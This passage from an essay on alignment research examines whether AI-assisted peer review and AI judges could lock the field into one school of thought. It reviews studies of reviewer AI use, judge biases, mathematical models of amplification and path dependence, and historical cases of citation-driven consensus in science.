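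A trial by Kim and colleagues at ICML 2026 bears more directly on decisions. They randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to one of two policies. The first banned language models, and the second allowed reviewers to use them to understand papers and polish reviews, but not to judge papers. Acceptance rates were 27.0% and 26.5%, respectively, and average scores were 3.31 and 3.32. Reviews were 5.5% to 7% longer under the second policy.

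This is the best evidence against the idea that AI assistance is already changing what gets published. But it is limited, because the trial randomized permission to use AI and many reviewers ignored the rules. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy admitted at least one forbidden use. By Pangram's estimate, 52.2% of reviews under the ban were human-written, against 37.0% under the permissive policy, so permission changed the writing of only about 15 reviews in 100. If permission affected scores only through AI text, dividing the 0.01-point difference in scores by 0.15 suggests that AI use raised a review's score by less than a tenth of a point.

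Averages can also hide a shift in scores between schools of research. If AI assistance raised the scores of empirical papers by a fifth of a point and lowered those of equally many theoretical papers by the same amount, the average wouldn't change. The organisers could check this by splitting the trial's results by type of research. So far, there is strong evidence that reviewers use AI and fairly good evidence that permitting modest use doesn't change average scores, but none on whether AI use favours a school.

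### AI models as judges

Ye and Benton used Opus in place of a human expert, so a model's biases can enter the training signal without any reviewer passing them on. In *LLM-REVal*, Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for such biases by simulating a conference. They took 100 real ICLR submissions on ten topics and had an AI system write a paper from each one's keywords. A second AI system then played three reviewers, the authors replying to them, and the area chair, who weighs the reviews.

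The AI papers beat their human counterparts in 66% of the pairs and lost in 26%. With a pass mark of 6 out of 10, 78% of the AI papers passed, compared with 49% of the human ones. To save time, Li and colleagues had the model predict the results of its experiments instead of running them, and some of its advantage may have come from predicting good results.

Unlike the AI reviewers, human judges favored the human papers, rating them better in 56.7% of cases and the AI papers better in 33.3%. But this check covered only 15 pairs, which Li and colleagues chose because they had the largest gaps between the AI reviewers' scores. The AI reviewers were most likely to be badly wrong on those pairs, so the check exaggerates how much human and AI judges disagree overall.

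In another experiment, they isolated the effect of style by having a language model reword human papers paragraph by paragraph while keeping the content. With 40% of the text reworded, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. That increase of 0.25 is nearly as large as the average gap of 0.28 between the AI and human papers, so prose style could account for a good part of the preference.

Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, found a different pattern in real reviews. They analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. They used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a language model, and called it AI-assisted if the estimate was above 15%. At ICLR, AI-assisted reviews scored human papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher.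 The 0.38-point difference looks like favouritism, and it remained after they adjusted for subject area.

Comparing different reviews of the same paper removed most of the extra leniency toward AI-assisted papers. Among the 10,945 papers with at least one review of each kind, the remaining leniency was 0.096 points (p = 0.058), just short of the usual threshold for significance. When the papers were sorted into four quality bands, using one human review of each paper as the gauge, no band showed a significant difference.

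Sharma and colleagues conclude that AI-assisted reviewers are lenient towards weak papers, whether or not AI helped write them, and that AI-assisted papers are more common among the weak ones. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the lowest band and 2.2% of the highest. This fits Emi's figures for ICLR 2026, where papers with more AI text received lower scores on average. Sharma and colleagues could still have missed a small preference for AI-assisted papers, since each band contained only 29 to 173 of them.

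People who use AI to help write reviews can overrule the model, so Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o write complete reviews by itself. It gave nearly every paper a 6 or a 7, regardless of quality. They avoided the newer GPT-5 because it might well have been trained on the real reviews. In taking this precaution, they assumed one link in the loop, that published judgements become training text for later judges.

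Under GRPO, even a judge's slight preferences can have a large effect on training, so a judge that gives everything about the same score can still do harm. If its scores barely reflect quality, its other preferences have more influence over what the research model learns. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may be better at telling strong papers from weak ones.

Area chairs also use AI. Up to 49% of their written decisions at ICLR 2025 showed signs of AI use. Among papers with the same reviewer scores at ICLR 2024 and 2025, the odds of acceptance were about 24% higher when the decision was AI-assisted. But the chairs don't seem to have copied the model's verdicts. Given the reviews of 230 papers, GPT-4o would have accepted 44, while the chairs accepted 107.

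### Judging papers by where they come from

An AI judge could also favour a school of thought indirectly, by favouring the organisations where its members work. Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, tested GPT-4o-mini with a method economists use to detect discrimination in hiring. They took ten papers from the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and changed only the author line, replacing the real authors with invented names and attaching each name to Harvard, Stanford or one of two much less famous public universities nearby.

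Papers from the less famous universities received lower quality scores in every field. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller, and most of it was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Howell and colleagues collected 80,000 answers to each question, which makes the averages precise, but the answers cover only ten papers and four universities.

The conferences described here hide authors' names, which could prevent this problem, but a developer who asks a model to rate proposals from its own staff might not. Hiding names may also fail because the model recognises the work. Before Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts, GPT-4o-mini correctly named who wrote six of the ten anonymous papers, because earlier versions or press coverage had been in its training data. A model might do at least as well in alignment, a field of several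 hundred people who post most of their work online. If the best-known alignment organisations mostly do empirical work, a judge that rewards a famous affiliation would favour empirical work even if it had no preference about methods.

### Are reviewers making the same points?

Reviewers can also become more alike without favouring anyone. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) measured how often reviewers of the same paper raise the same problems. GPT-6 Luna, a language model, listed the criticisms in each review and grouped those describing the same problem. The overlap between two reviews is the number of problems they share, divided by the number in the shorter list. If one review raises five problems, the other raises eight and they share two, the overlap is 40%.

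At ICLR, the average overlap rose from 12.0% for the 2026 conference to 21.3% for 2027. Each review still raised about seven problems, but the number of different problems raised by three reviews of a paper fell from 19.9 to 19.0. The number of new problems the third review added fell from 6.12 to 5.46.

Some of this seems to come from AI. In 2026 and 2027, two reviews of the same paper overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more when a detector flagged both as AI-written or AI-edited than when it flagged neither. Gusev tested two other explanations. When a model rewrote old human reviews from outlines of their points, overlap rose by only 0.9 points, so the gap probably isn't mainly due to similar wording making criticisms easier to match. Among reviews from before ChatGPT, those with the highest detector scores did not overlap noticeably more than the others, which suggests that the detector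 isn't just picking out reviewers who make obvious criticisms with or without AI.

Overlap between unflagged reviews rose too, from 10.8% to 14.5%. Those reviewers may have used AI without leaving a trace in the text, or something else may have changed. If overlap between all pairs of reviews had risen only as much as it did between unflagged ones, the overall increase would have been 3.7 points instead of 9.3.

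The direction of the change is more certain than its size. Three other language models repeated the analysis on a sample and also found a rise, but their estimates of the level of overlap differed. People checked only the extraction of the criticisms, so nobody knows how well the grouping matches human judgement. AI systems also wrote the paper's code and text from Gusev's idea and outlines.

More overlap between reviewers could be a good sign. If a paper has a fatal error, both reviewers should mention it, and an AI tool might help them find it. Gusev didn't measure whether the criticisms were correct. The concern for a panel of raters is that their judgements become more alike, because three people who consult the same model may give fewer than three independent opinions.

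### From preferences about prose to preferences about research

A rater that prefers AI-written text would give an AI-written paper in agent foundations the same bonus for its prose as an AI-written paper about experiments. The bonus would favour one school only if that school used more AI to write its papers.

Suppose that AI systems write 80% of empirical papers and 20% of theoretical ones, and that AI judges add 0.28 points for AI text, the gap reported in *LLM-REVal*. Empirical papers would then score 0.17 points higher on average than equally good theoretical papers. With the 0.096-point bonus that Sharma and colleagues found within papers, the advantage would be about 0.06 points. Human reviewers who dislike AI prose would have the opposite effect.

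Li and colleagues found another bias that could matter more for alignment. Human-written papers tended to get lower scores from the AI reviewers when their abstracts used more words about subjects such as bias, risk, attacks and limitations. A few of these papers were still failing after five rounds of revision, although real ICLR reviewers had given them about 5 out of 10 and the conference had accepted one. AI-written papers used the same kinds of words in a more upbeat tone, and tended to score higher when they used more of them.

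A lot of alignment research reports bad news, such as evidence that a safety method fails or an argument that a whole class of experiments can't settle a question. An AI judge with this bias might underrate a theorist's warning and overrate an empiricist's proposed fix. But the finding is based on keyword counts in 100 human-written papers about other subjects, and empirical researchers also publish plenty of bad news.

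To find out whether AI judges prefer a school, researchers would have to vary the school and the prose separately. They could collect 30 proposals from each of the three schools, all about the same problem, such as how to detect a hidden goal. Each proposal would have two anonymous versions, the author's original and one reworded by a language model. Members of every school and several AI models would then score all 180 texts. If rewording raised the models' scores by the same amount for each school, the models would be biased toward the reworded prose. If the models scored one school's proposals higher than a balanced human panel did, even in the same prose, they would favor that school.

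A balanced panel is only a reference point, because the schools disagree about what deserves a high score. Researchers could therefore also plant a clear error in half of the proposals and check whether a judge misses it more often in one school's work.

The loop also requires that earlier research cause the preference. To test this, researchers could train two copies of the same model on different sets of alignment papers, one split evenly between schools and the other 90% empirical, with equal amounts of text and the same prose style. Both copies would then score the same proposals. To test people, a fellowship could randomly assign balanced or lopsided reading lists and ask fellows to score a set of proposals before they start and after they finish. With 120 fellows, a simple comparison of the final scores would probably detect an average difference of half a standard deviation, but not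 one much smaller.

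## Under what conditions does one school take over?

Fellowships may pick newcomers who resemble their mentors, and an AI judge may slightly prefer one kind of paper. Such effects lead to a takeover only if they compound faster than other influences dilute them. A small mathematical model makes this condition exact. It is built from the training formula that turns a majority of raters into a larger majority of research. Nobody has fitted the model to data, so its percentages are illustrations rather than forecasts.

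### A model with two schools

Let x be the rater share, the fraction of raters who belong to the larger of two schools. If the research model starts each round from an even mix, the larger school's share of the new papers is

y = x^γ / (x^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

Here γ is again the amplification exponent, the power to which training raises the raters' odds.

Now suppose that newcomers join the two schools in proportion to the papers they read. A fraction ε of the next panel, the outside share, learned the field elsewhere and splits evenly between the schools. The next rater share is then

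next x = (1 − ε)y + ε/2

A round might last a year, or one generation of models.

With γ = 2 and no outside raters, a school that starts with 60% of the panel grows to 69%, 84%, 96% and 99.8% in four rounds, because each round squares the odds. With γ = 1, it stays at 60% indefinitely. With γ = 1.1, it still takes over, but needs 18 rounds to pass 90%. With γ = 10, it passes 98% in the first round.

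Outside raters pull the panel back towards an even split. To see whether they pull hard enough, start with a panel at 51%. Training multiplies the one-point lead by about γ, and the outside raters then shrink it by a factor of 1 − ε. The lead dies away only if

(1 − ε)γ < 1

For γ = 2, more than half of each new panel must therefore come from outside. For γ = 10, more than 90% must.

Outside raters still limit the takeover when there are too few of them to keep the split even. The table shows the larger school's final share, which is the same whether its initial lead was large or small.

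| Outside share ε | Raters, γ = 2 | Papers, γ = 2 | Raters, γ = 10 | Papers, γ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% | 99.7% | 95% | over 99.99% |
| 0.2 | 89% | 98% | 90% | over 99.99% |
| 0.4 | 72% | 87% | 80% | over 99.99% |
| 0.6 | 50% | 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 50% | 60% | 98% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

With γ = 10 and ε = 0.8, one school settles at 60% of the panel but produces 98% of the research. Checking only the panel would miss most of the takeover.

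The outside raters also have to be balanced. If 70% of them belong to the larger school, then with γ = 2 and ε = 0.6 that school's share settles near 80% of the panel and 94% of the papers, even though ε is above the threshold. Outsiders drawn from alignment as a whole probably wouldn't be balanced, since so few people work on agent foundations.

A settled majority can also survive a serious setback. With γ = 2 and ε = 0.2, the larger school has 89% of the raters. If a dramatic failure of its methods persuades 30% of its raters to switch schools, its share drops to 62%, but if nothing else changes, it is back at 87% four rounds later. To reverse the majority, about 44% of the larger school's raters would have to switch in a single round.

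### Chance in a small field

In this model, a school that starts with 51% always wins. In a real field of several hundred people, a few hires or one well-timed paper could overturn such a small lead.

Mathematicians study this kind of chance with Pólya urns. The simplest urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Each turn, someone draws a ball at random, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour. As the draws continue, the share of red balls settles towards a fixed value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

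*Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback* (Gottfried and Grosskinsky, 2023) describes what happens when the chance of adding a ball of a given colour to an urn depends on that colour's count raised to some power. For two colours, this is the same formula as the one for y, applied one ball at a time. If the exponent is below 1, the shares become equal whatever the starting mix. If it is exactly 1, the shares settle at a random split and stay there. If it is above 1, one colour is eventually added at every draw, and chance partly determines which colour that is.

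A small lead at the start makes a colour much more likely to take over the urn. With an exponent of 2 and a start of 53 balls to 47, the larger colour has about an 85% chance of a monopoly, according to a formula that Gottfried and Grosskinsky review. With a start of 60 to 40, it is nearly certain to win. So chance could decide between two schools of similar size, but a school that is already far behind probably wouldn't win by chance.

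A long balanced period isn't much reassurance either. *Tails of explosive birth processes and applications to non-linear Pólya urns* (2024) examines urns in which the colours have different exponents and finds that a late monopoly can in some cases set in suddenly, after both colours had been winning draws.

Economists use the term path dependence for processes like this, in which early accidents determine a lasting outcome. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) models buyers choosing between two technologies. Half of the buyers naturally prefer the first and half the second, and they arrive in random order. If a technology's popularity doesn't affect its value, everyone buys their favourite and the market splits evenly. If each technology improves as more people adopt it, one eventually gets so far ahead that even buyers who naturally prefer the other choose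 it, and from then on everyone buys the leader. The published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), stresses that the winner need not be the better technology.

Research schools may also become more attractive as they grow, because a large one offers more mentors, software and jobs. Suppose a student's preference for theory is worth ten points to her, and each paper in the empirical school's lead adds a tenth of a point to that school's appeal. She switches once the lead passes 100 papers, though she might still think theory is the better approach. A research model that writes 500 papers a year, nearly all empirical, would create that lead within months.

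Arthur notes that two competing technologies can both survive if the benefits of popularity level off. This exception could apply to research, where a student needs one good mentor and the hundredth adds little.

### When the starting model changes too

In the two-school model, the research model starts every round from an even mix of the two schools. But developers build new systems on language models trained on recent papers, so the starting mix would drift too.

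If the raters and the starting model both have the same mix of schools as the latest literature, the starting model's odds raise the exponent from 1/β to 1 + 1/β. With β = 1, the exponent rises from 1 to 2, and a panel that would have stayed at 60% reaches 99.8% in four rounds.

Outside raters can't prevent this takeover by themselves. The starting model carries the whole of the previous lead into the next round, and the raters add to it as long as they lean the same way at all. Some of the training text has to be balanced too. If a fraction ω of the alignment research in that text comes from outside the loop and is evenly split, an even split is stable only when

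(1 − ε)/β < ω

When half of the text comes from outside, more than half of the raters must also come from outside if β = 1, and more than 95% if β = 0.1.

This kind of loop doesn't need a reward model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) studies image generators whose users pick their favourite from several outputs and whose developer trains the next version on those picks. When users choose from very many outputs, t rounds of this have the same effect as one round of preference training with β = 1/t, where a smaller β means stronger training. Ten rounds of mild selection can therefore do as much as one round of strong training. If 60% of users prefer one of two styles and their tastes never change, that style goes from half of the output to 98% in ten rounds.

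In one of their experiments, a classifier scored generated images from ten classes, such as aeroplanes and cats, and the selection favoured images it could label confidently. The selection rule did not favour any class explicitly, but the classes became increasingly unequal, presumably because some are easier to recognise. A preference for clear, confident papers could likewise favour whichever school finds them easier to write. In the experiment, the classes stayed roughly equal when two thirds of the training images were real photographs.

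*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to modelling the full loop, because its users' tastes also move towards whatever the generator produces. Wei, Xie and colleagues prove that if developers train only on selected outputs, any item with a large enough early advantage takes over completely. But if developers add enough fresh reference data in every round, the system reaches the same final mix from any starting point.

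In a similar test on images, simulated users who initially preferred aeroplanes drove the share of aeroplanes from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds, and users who initially preferred cats ended up with mostly cats. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, the classes stayed close to equal in both cases.

We learn less about changing tastes from these experiments than from the theory. The users' tastes moved only 1% of the way towards the generator's output each round, and they already favoured the winning class completely at the start, so selection by users with fixed tastes would have produced nearly the same takeover. Wei and colleagues found lock-in at every speed of taste change they tried, but they simulated the users with a formula throughout. Their proof that reference data works is also very conservative. At the strength of preference in the experiments, it would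 apply only if less than one training item in ten billion came from the generator. They observed the good result with 10%, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

It therefore remains uncertain how much old or independent data a developer needs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) reports that a limited amount of real data was not enough when some of the data was selected maliciously. Keeping old data also protects variety less than it might appear to. In *The Alignment Game*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in which models kept their variety if developers added new outputs to the old data, and lost it faster if the outputs replaced the old data. But they point out that the original data becomes a vanishing fraction of a growing collection. If a research group has 200 old papers and its research model writes 500 a year,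 the old papers make up 29% of the collection after one year and under 4% after ten.

Falahati and colleagues also study selection by two parties whose tastes may differ but don't change. The owner of a model picks the outputs it will learn from, and the public then picks which of its new outputs to keep and share. If the two parties share some or all of their favourites, only the shared ones survive. If they share none, some of the owner's favourites survive, and the public's choices influence which ones.

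In alignment, the last case would mean that a developer's panel could overrule the rest of the field without trying to persuade it. But this depends on how Falahati and colleagues arrange the steps. Their model learns directly from the owner's picks, and they assume that the public's picks barely change the data for the next round. If both selections fully carried over and each side chose from many outputs, their preferences would add up and the order wouldn't matter.

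They also prove, more generally, that when the two sides' favourites differ, no process of this type can keep what each side alone values, give both sides equal influence, and reach the same result from every starting point all at once.

### Counting the same opinion twice

Nobody in the models so far learns anything about which school is right. Qiu and colleagues show that even a steady supply of evidence may not break the loop.

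One analysis considers a group of people trying to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every person makes a noisy measurement, and an AI model combines everyone's current opinions and reports the result to the group. People treat that result as independent evidence, although it already contains what they told the model a step earlier, so they count their own opinions twice. The model then learns these overconfident opinions and repeats them, and people count them again.

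Two numbers describe the trust between the people and the model. The model gives weight λ1 to each person's stated confidence, and each person gives weight λ2 to the model's. A weight of 1 means taking the confidence at face value, and 0.5 means treating the opinion as half as precise as it claims to be. If there are N participants, one of them the model, the critical condition is

(N − 1)λ1λ2 = 1

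At or below this threshold, the group's estimate converges on the truth. Above it, the probability of converging on the truth is zero, however many measurements people make.

With 20 raters and one model, N − 1 is 20, so the product λ1λ2 must exceed 1/20. If trust is equal in both directions, a value above about 0.22 each way is enough, so each side can discount the other's stated confidence by more than three quarters and still end up locked in.

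If the raters and the model each trust the other at 0.3, an opinion's weight is multiplied by 20 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 1.8, each time it passes from the raters to the model and back. The raters' measurements accumulate only at a steady rate, so the recycled opinions soon outweigh them. If trust is 0.2 both ways, the factor is 0.8, so the recycled opinions fade and the new measurements outweigh them. In simulations, the groups approached the true value when this factor was 0.9, but all 15 groups became confident of a wrong value when it was 1.1.

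Adding raters lowers the mutual trust needed for lock-in, whereas pooling more independent estimates usually improves accuracy. With 100 raters, mutual trust above 0.1 is enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues caution that people may trust each opinion less as a group grows, so a large group won't necessarily cross the threshold.

The theorem shows that the final estimate is wrong, but not that the error is large. Early measurements dominate the estimate, and if 20 careful raters made them, their average might be close to the truth. The mechanism also depends on raters failing to account for the model having learned from them. A rater who knew this could give the model's agreement less weight. In alignment research, the danger is greatest where early opinions share an error, because averaging doesn't remove it.

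### A simulation and a year of chat logs

Qiu and colleagues then looked for the effect in a language-based simulation. GPT-4.1 nano, a small language model, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. It also played an authority that read all 100 opinions and announced a summary. The simulated people believed the authority was an expert and revised their views after hearing the summary.

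On all four topics tested, the group converged near one end of the scale. In one run, about how history should judge US Supreme Court justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps, with an average near the middle. After 200 rounds, they clustered around 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The result held across eight runs, but the design made agreement likely. The simulated people had instructions on how far to trust the authority and never received new facts. One language model played every part, so its tendencies could account for some of the drift. Qiu and colleagues call the simulation simplified and would like to see one in which people also receive new evidence.

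For evidence about real people, they used WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 over about a year. They extracted the concepts in the users' messages and arranged them in a tree from general to specific. Their main measure of diversity is high when two randomly chosen concepts are on distant branches of the tree. They focused on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

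If the loop were narrowing people's ideas, diversity should fall over time. It fell among messages to GPT-4 but rose among messages to GPT-3.5. Qiu and colleagues also expected the trend to turn downward whenever OpenAI replaced one version of a model with a newer one, since the newer version would have learned from more recent human text. On their main measure, it did at all three replacements they could study. The other measures mostly agreed, though the results for the last GPT-3.5 update were mixed.

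They also followed the most active 1% of users, to check that the change wasn't just due to different people using the site. All six versions of this analysis pointed towards lower diversity after updates, but only two were statistically significant. The version using their main measure narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07).

Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Something else could have changed around the same dates. A new version might also change what people ask just by answering differently, even if it had learned nothing from them. And people could discuss fewer topics without their beliefs becoming less varied. The chat logs are weak evidence for the loop in general, and they don't show whether researchers' standards change.

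### Agreeing too soon

A worse theory can win even if researchers share their results honestly and never double-count them. Philosophers of science have studied this with simulated scientists who choose between theories, test the one that looks best, and tell their colleagues what they find. If the better theory does badly in early tests by chance and everyone hears the results at once, they may all drop it, and then nobody produces the results that would have vindicated it.

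*The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) found that in some contexts a community was more reliable, but slower, when its members knew less about one another's results. *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2009) found that scientists with extreme initial beliefs could also keep a neglected theory alive. But when the scientists had both limited information and extreme beliefs, they never agreed, even on the truth. Zollman concluded that a field needs transient diversity, which lasts long enough to test the alternatives fairly and then ends.

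The advice to communicate less has weaker support than the case for transient diversity. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) re-examined that advice, and results of this kind change with a model's settings, whereas the benefit of transient diversity appears in more of the models. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) adds that arrangements that preserve diversity can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

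If everyone in a field used the same research model, the field would be close to the most connected case. One early failure of a theoretical approach could then lower the scores of all similar proposals at once, whereas separate groups might react at different times and some would keep pursuing the approach.

### Which assumptions matter most

The two-school model leaves out a lot, and some of the omissions make takeover look easier than it would be.

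Having more than two schools does little to prevent a takeover. If three schools start with 40%, 30% and 30% of the raters, and the same formula applies with γ = 2 and no outside raters, the largest school's share grows to 47%, 61%, 83% and then 98%. It takes over despite starting without a majority. The threshold for keeping an equal split is also the same as with two schools.

Loyalty makes a much bigger difference. The model has every rater always choose their own school's paper. If each does so with probability ℓ, the condition for a stable even split becomes

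(1 − ε)γ(2ℓ − 1) < 1

When raters are only slightly partisan (ℓ = 0.55), the left side is exactly 1 even with γ = 10 and no outside raters, and a panel at 60% barely moves from one round to the next. With ℓ = 0.8 and the same γ, the left side is 6 without outside raters, and more than 83% of each panel would have to come from outside to bring it below 1. Nobody has measured ℓ for alignment researchers, so it is unknown which side of the threshold the field is on.

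Newcomers may also be less impressionable than the model assumes. In the model, they adopt schools in exact proportion to the papers in circulation, but real newcomers may read few AI-written papers or give more weight to a mentor. If half of them ignored the new literature and split evenly between the schools, that half would count as outside raters, even if they trained alongside the others.

The model also contains no evidence about which school is right, so a 60% majority wins whether its views are true or false. Now suppose that evidence doubles the odds of the correct school's research in every round, on top of the effect of training. With γ = 2 and no outside raters, a correct minority then wins if it starts with more than a third of the raters and disappears if it starts with less.

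## Has science locked itself into fashions without AI?

Long before AI, scientists judged one another's work and students learned from what older scientists had published. The AI loop would be a faster version of an old problem if this had often trapped whole fields in error, but the evidence for that is mixed. Popular work attracts more attention than its quality explains, and famous scientists deter newcomers. However, most studies of these effects document inequality and delay, and the clearest case of researchers ignoring contrary evidence concerns one narrow claim about a muscle disease.

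### Cumulative advantage

The sociologist Robert Merton named the basic mechanism in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew in which those who have much receive more. If a famous scientist and an unknown one make the same discovery, the famous one tends to get most of the credit. Credit brings grants, students and better colleagues, which make the next discovery easier. Merton thought a similar process concentrated talent and resources across science. He saw some benefit in this, because recognition helps give leading scientists the confidence to take on risky but important problems.

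Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, turned the idea into a model of citations in 1976. Each new paper cites older ones, and an older paper's chance of being cited is proportional to the citations it already has, plus one so that uncited papers have a chance too. If three papers have 9, 4 and 0 citations, the next citation goes to them with probabilities of 10/16, 5/16 and 1/16, or about 63%, 31% and 6%. The model doesn't include merit, yet it reproduces the real pattern, in which a few papers have a great many citations and most have hardly any. Price's rule is like an amplification exponent of 1, so a lead gained by early luck lasts, but no paper ends up with all the citations.

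A citation records that somebody found a paper useful, and it also leads other readers to that paper. A count of 600 citations therefore partly reflects how useful the paper is and partly how visible it was when it had 300. A reward model trained on citations learns from both and cannot separate them. Historians have the same difficulty because nobody can rerun a paper's history.

### Rerunning history with songs

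Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, got round this by running several histories at once. On their website, Music Lab, 14,341 people, mostly recruited from a site for teenagers, could listen to songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Each of two experiments used 48 songs. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands. The rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Salganik and colleagues randomly divided this second group among eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting at zero.

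The experiment measured a song's quality by its share of downloads among people who couldn't see the download counts. In all eight worlds, popular songs were more popular than their quality alone would have made them, and unpopular songs were less popular. The hits also differed from world to world. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

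In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, participants in the eight worlds saw a single column with the most downloaded song at the top, and the songs' success became more unequal and harder to predict. A search engine that sorts papers by citation count presents them in much the same way.

The song experiment is a reason to discount agreement among people who can see one another's choices when merit is hard to judge, as it often is in alignment. Anyone who saw only one of the eight charts would have thought that it reflected the audience's taste. The comparison with science is limited, because teenagers choosing free songs have little at stake, "quality" in the experiment means only what this audience liked, and scientists can check a paper against data.

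### Large fields with fixed favourites

In Price's model, a new paper can slowly become highly cited as readers find it in other papers' reference lists. Chu and Evans (2021), in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, argue that this stops happening when a field has too many new papers. They analysed about 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects from 1960 to 2014, comparing years when a subject had few new papers with years when it had many.

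| Estimate from the fitted trends | 1,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between one year's ranking of the 50 most-cited papers and the next year's | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| Median time for a successful paper to reach the top 0.1% | 9 years | under 1 year |
| New papers that disrupt earlier work | 49% | 13% |

A paper counts as disruptive if later papers tend to cite it without also citing the work it built on. The middle row covers only the papers that reached the top, so it may look more encouraging than it is. In large fields, a new paper was less likely to reach the top, and the papers that did got there almost immediately.

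Citations also became more concentrated. When electrical engineering grew from about 10,000 papers a year to 100,000, the share of citations going to its top 1% of papers rose from 8.6% to 16.7%, and the bottom half's share fell from 43.7% to just over 20%.

Chu and Evans suggest that overloaded readers make sense of a new paper by asking which famous paper it resembles, so authors tie their work to famous ones. Senior scientists did this too. The size of a field at the time of writing affected what they cited much more than its size when they entered it, which suggests they were responding to the current volume of papers and not just repeating what they had learned as students.

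The causation could also run the other way. As Chu and Evans explain in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, a young field might explore until it finds a fruitful set of core papers, which then help it grow. Field size still had an effect after they adjusted for the passage of time, but they can't rule this explanation out. A fixed list of most-cited papers also doesn't mean that a field is stuck. Molecular biology has kept advancing even though its most-cited article, which describes a way to measure protein, has been the same every year since 1982.

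Alignment researchers publish far fewer than 100,000 papers a year. If research models multiplied that output, though, human readers would face the kind of overload that Chu and Evans describe. AI readers could get through all the papers, but they would need a standard for deciding which ones mattered.

### What happens after a star dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin tested this on biomedical research in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019). They found 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. Using an algorithm that groups articles by topic, they identified 3,076 small subfields in which these scientists had worked and compared those subfields with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who had not died.

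After a star scientist died, their former co-authors published about 21% less in the subfield, relative to the comparison group. Everyone else published about 9% more. This increase was largest for the most influential work. Non-collaborators published about 38% more papers that ended up in the top 1% by citations, but no more that ended up in the bottom quarter.

Most of this growth came from people who had done little or no work in the subfield before. They generally took up its existing questions but used newer ideas from elsewhere and often didn't cite the star.

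The stars don't seem to have deliberately blocked outsiders. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on grant review panels at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and another three edited journals. Outsiders may instead have thought it too risky to challenge somebody famous. The increase was about 13% where the star had more citations than the median and 4% where the star had fewer. Entry also seemed weaker in subfields where researchers shared a narrow set of ideas, or where the star's collaborators sat on grant panels, although some of these differences could be due to chance.

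So incumbents can hold back good work without meaning to. The newcomers' papers didn't generally overturn what the subfield believed, so there is no sign that the stars had been defending errors. The newcomers' total output didn't rise, so other subfields lost work they would otherwise have received. Planck's remark seems to describe ordinary research better than revolutions, since earlier studies cited by Azoulay and colleagues found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept a real change of paradigm.

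### How citations settled a claim about muscle disease

Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a case in which evidence against a belief had almost no effect. The belief was that in patients with inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce β-amyloid, which injures them. β-amyloid is a protein best known for building up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected 242 papers that discussed the claim and followed the 675 citations they used to support their statements about it.

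Ten of the papers mattered most because they reported relevant experiments. Four, all from one laboratory, supported the claim, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data. The other six weakened or contradicted it. In three of those six, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected muscle fibres in 28. The other seven patients had five affected fibres or fewer, in samples that typically contain thousands. The four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to the ten papers.

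Nobody refuted the critical papers. Later authors mostly cited reviews, and the reviews cited the supportive experiments. Of all the citation chains leading from later papers back through earlier ones, 95% pass through four reviews by a single research group.

Some statements also became more certain as authors repeated them. The supportive laboratory had suggested that β-amyloid might build up before other damage appears. Later papers cited that suggestion as an established finding, though nobody had done a new experiment to support it. Greenberg also obtained nine successful grant applications to the NIH, and eight of them cited the evidence selectively or presented unsupported statements as fact.

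Scientists can overlook conflicting evidence without being dishonest. In *The psychology of experimental psychologists*, a specialist in children's language problems recalls giving talks for a year or two that cited three twin studies and left out a fourth with a very different result. She knew the fourth study well and had collaborated with its authors, but it didn't come to mind because it didn't fit the view she had formed.

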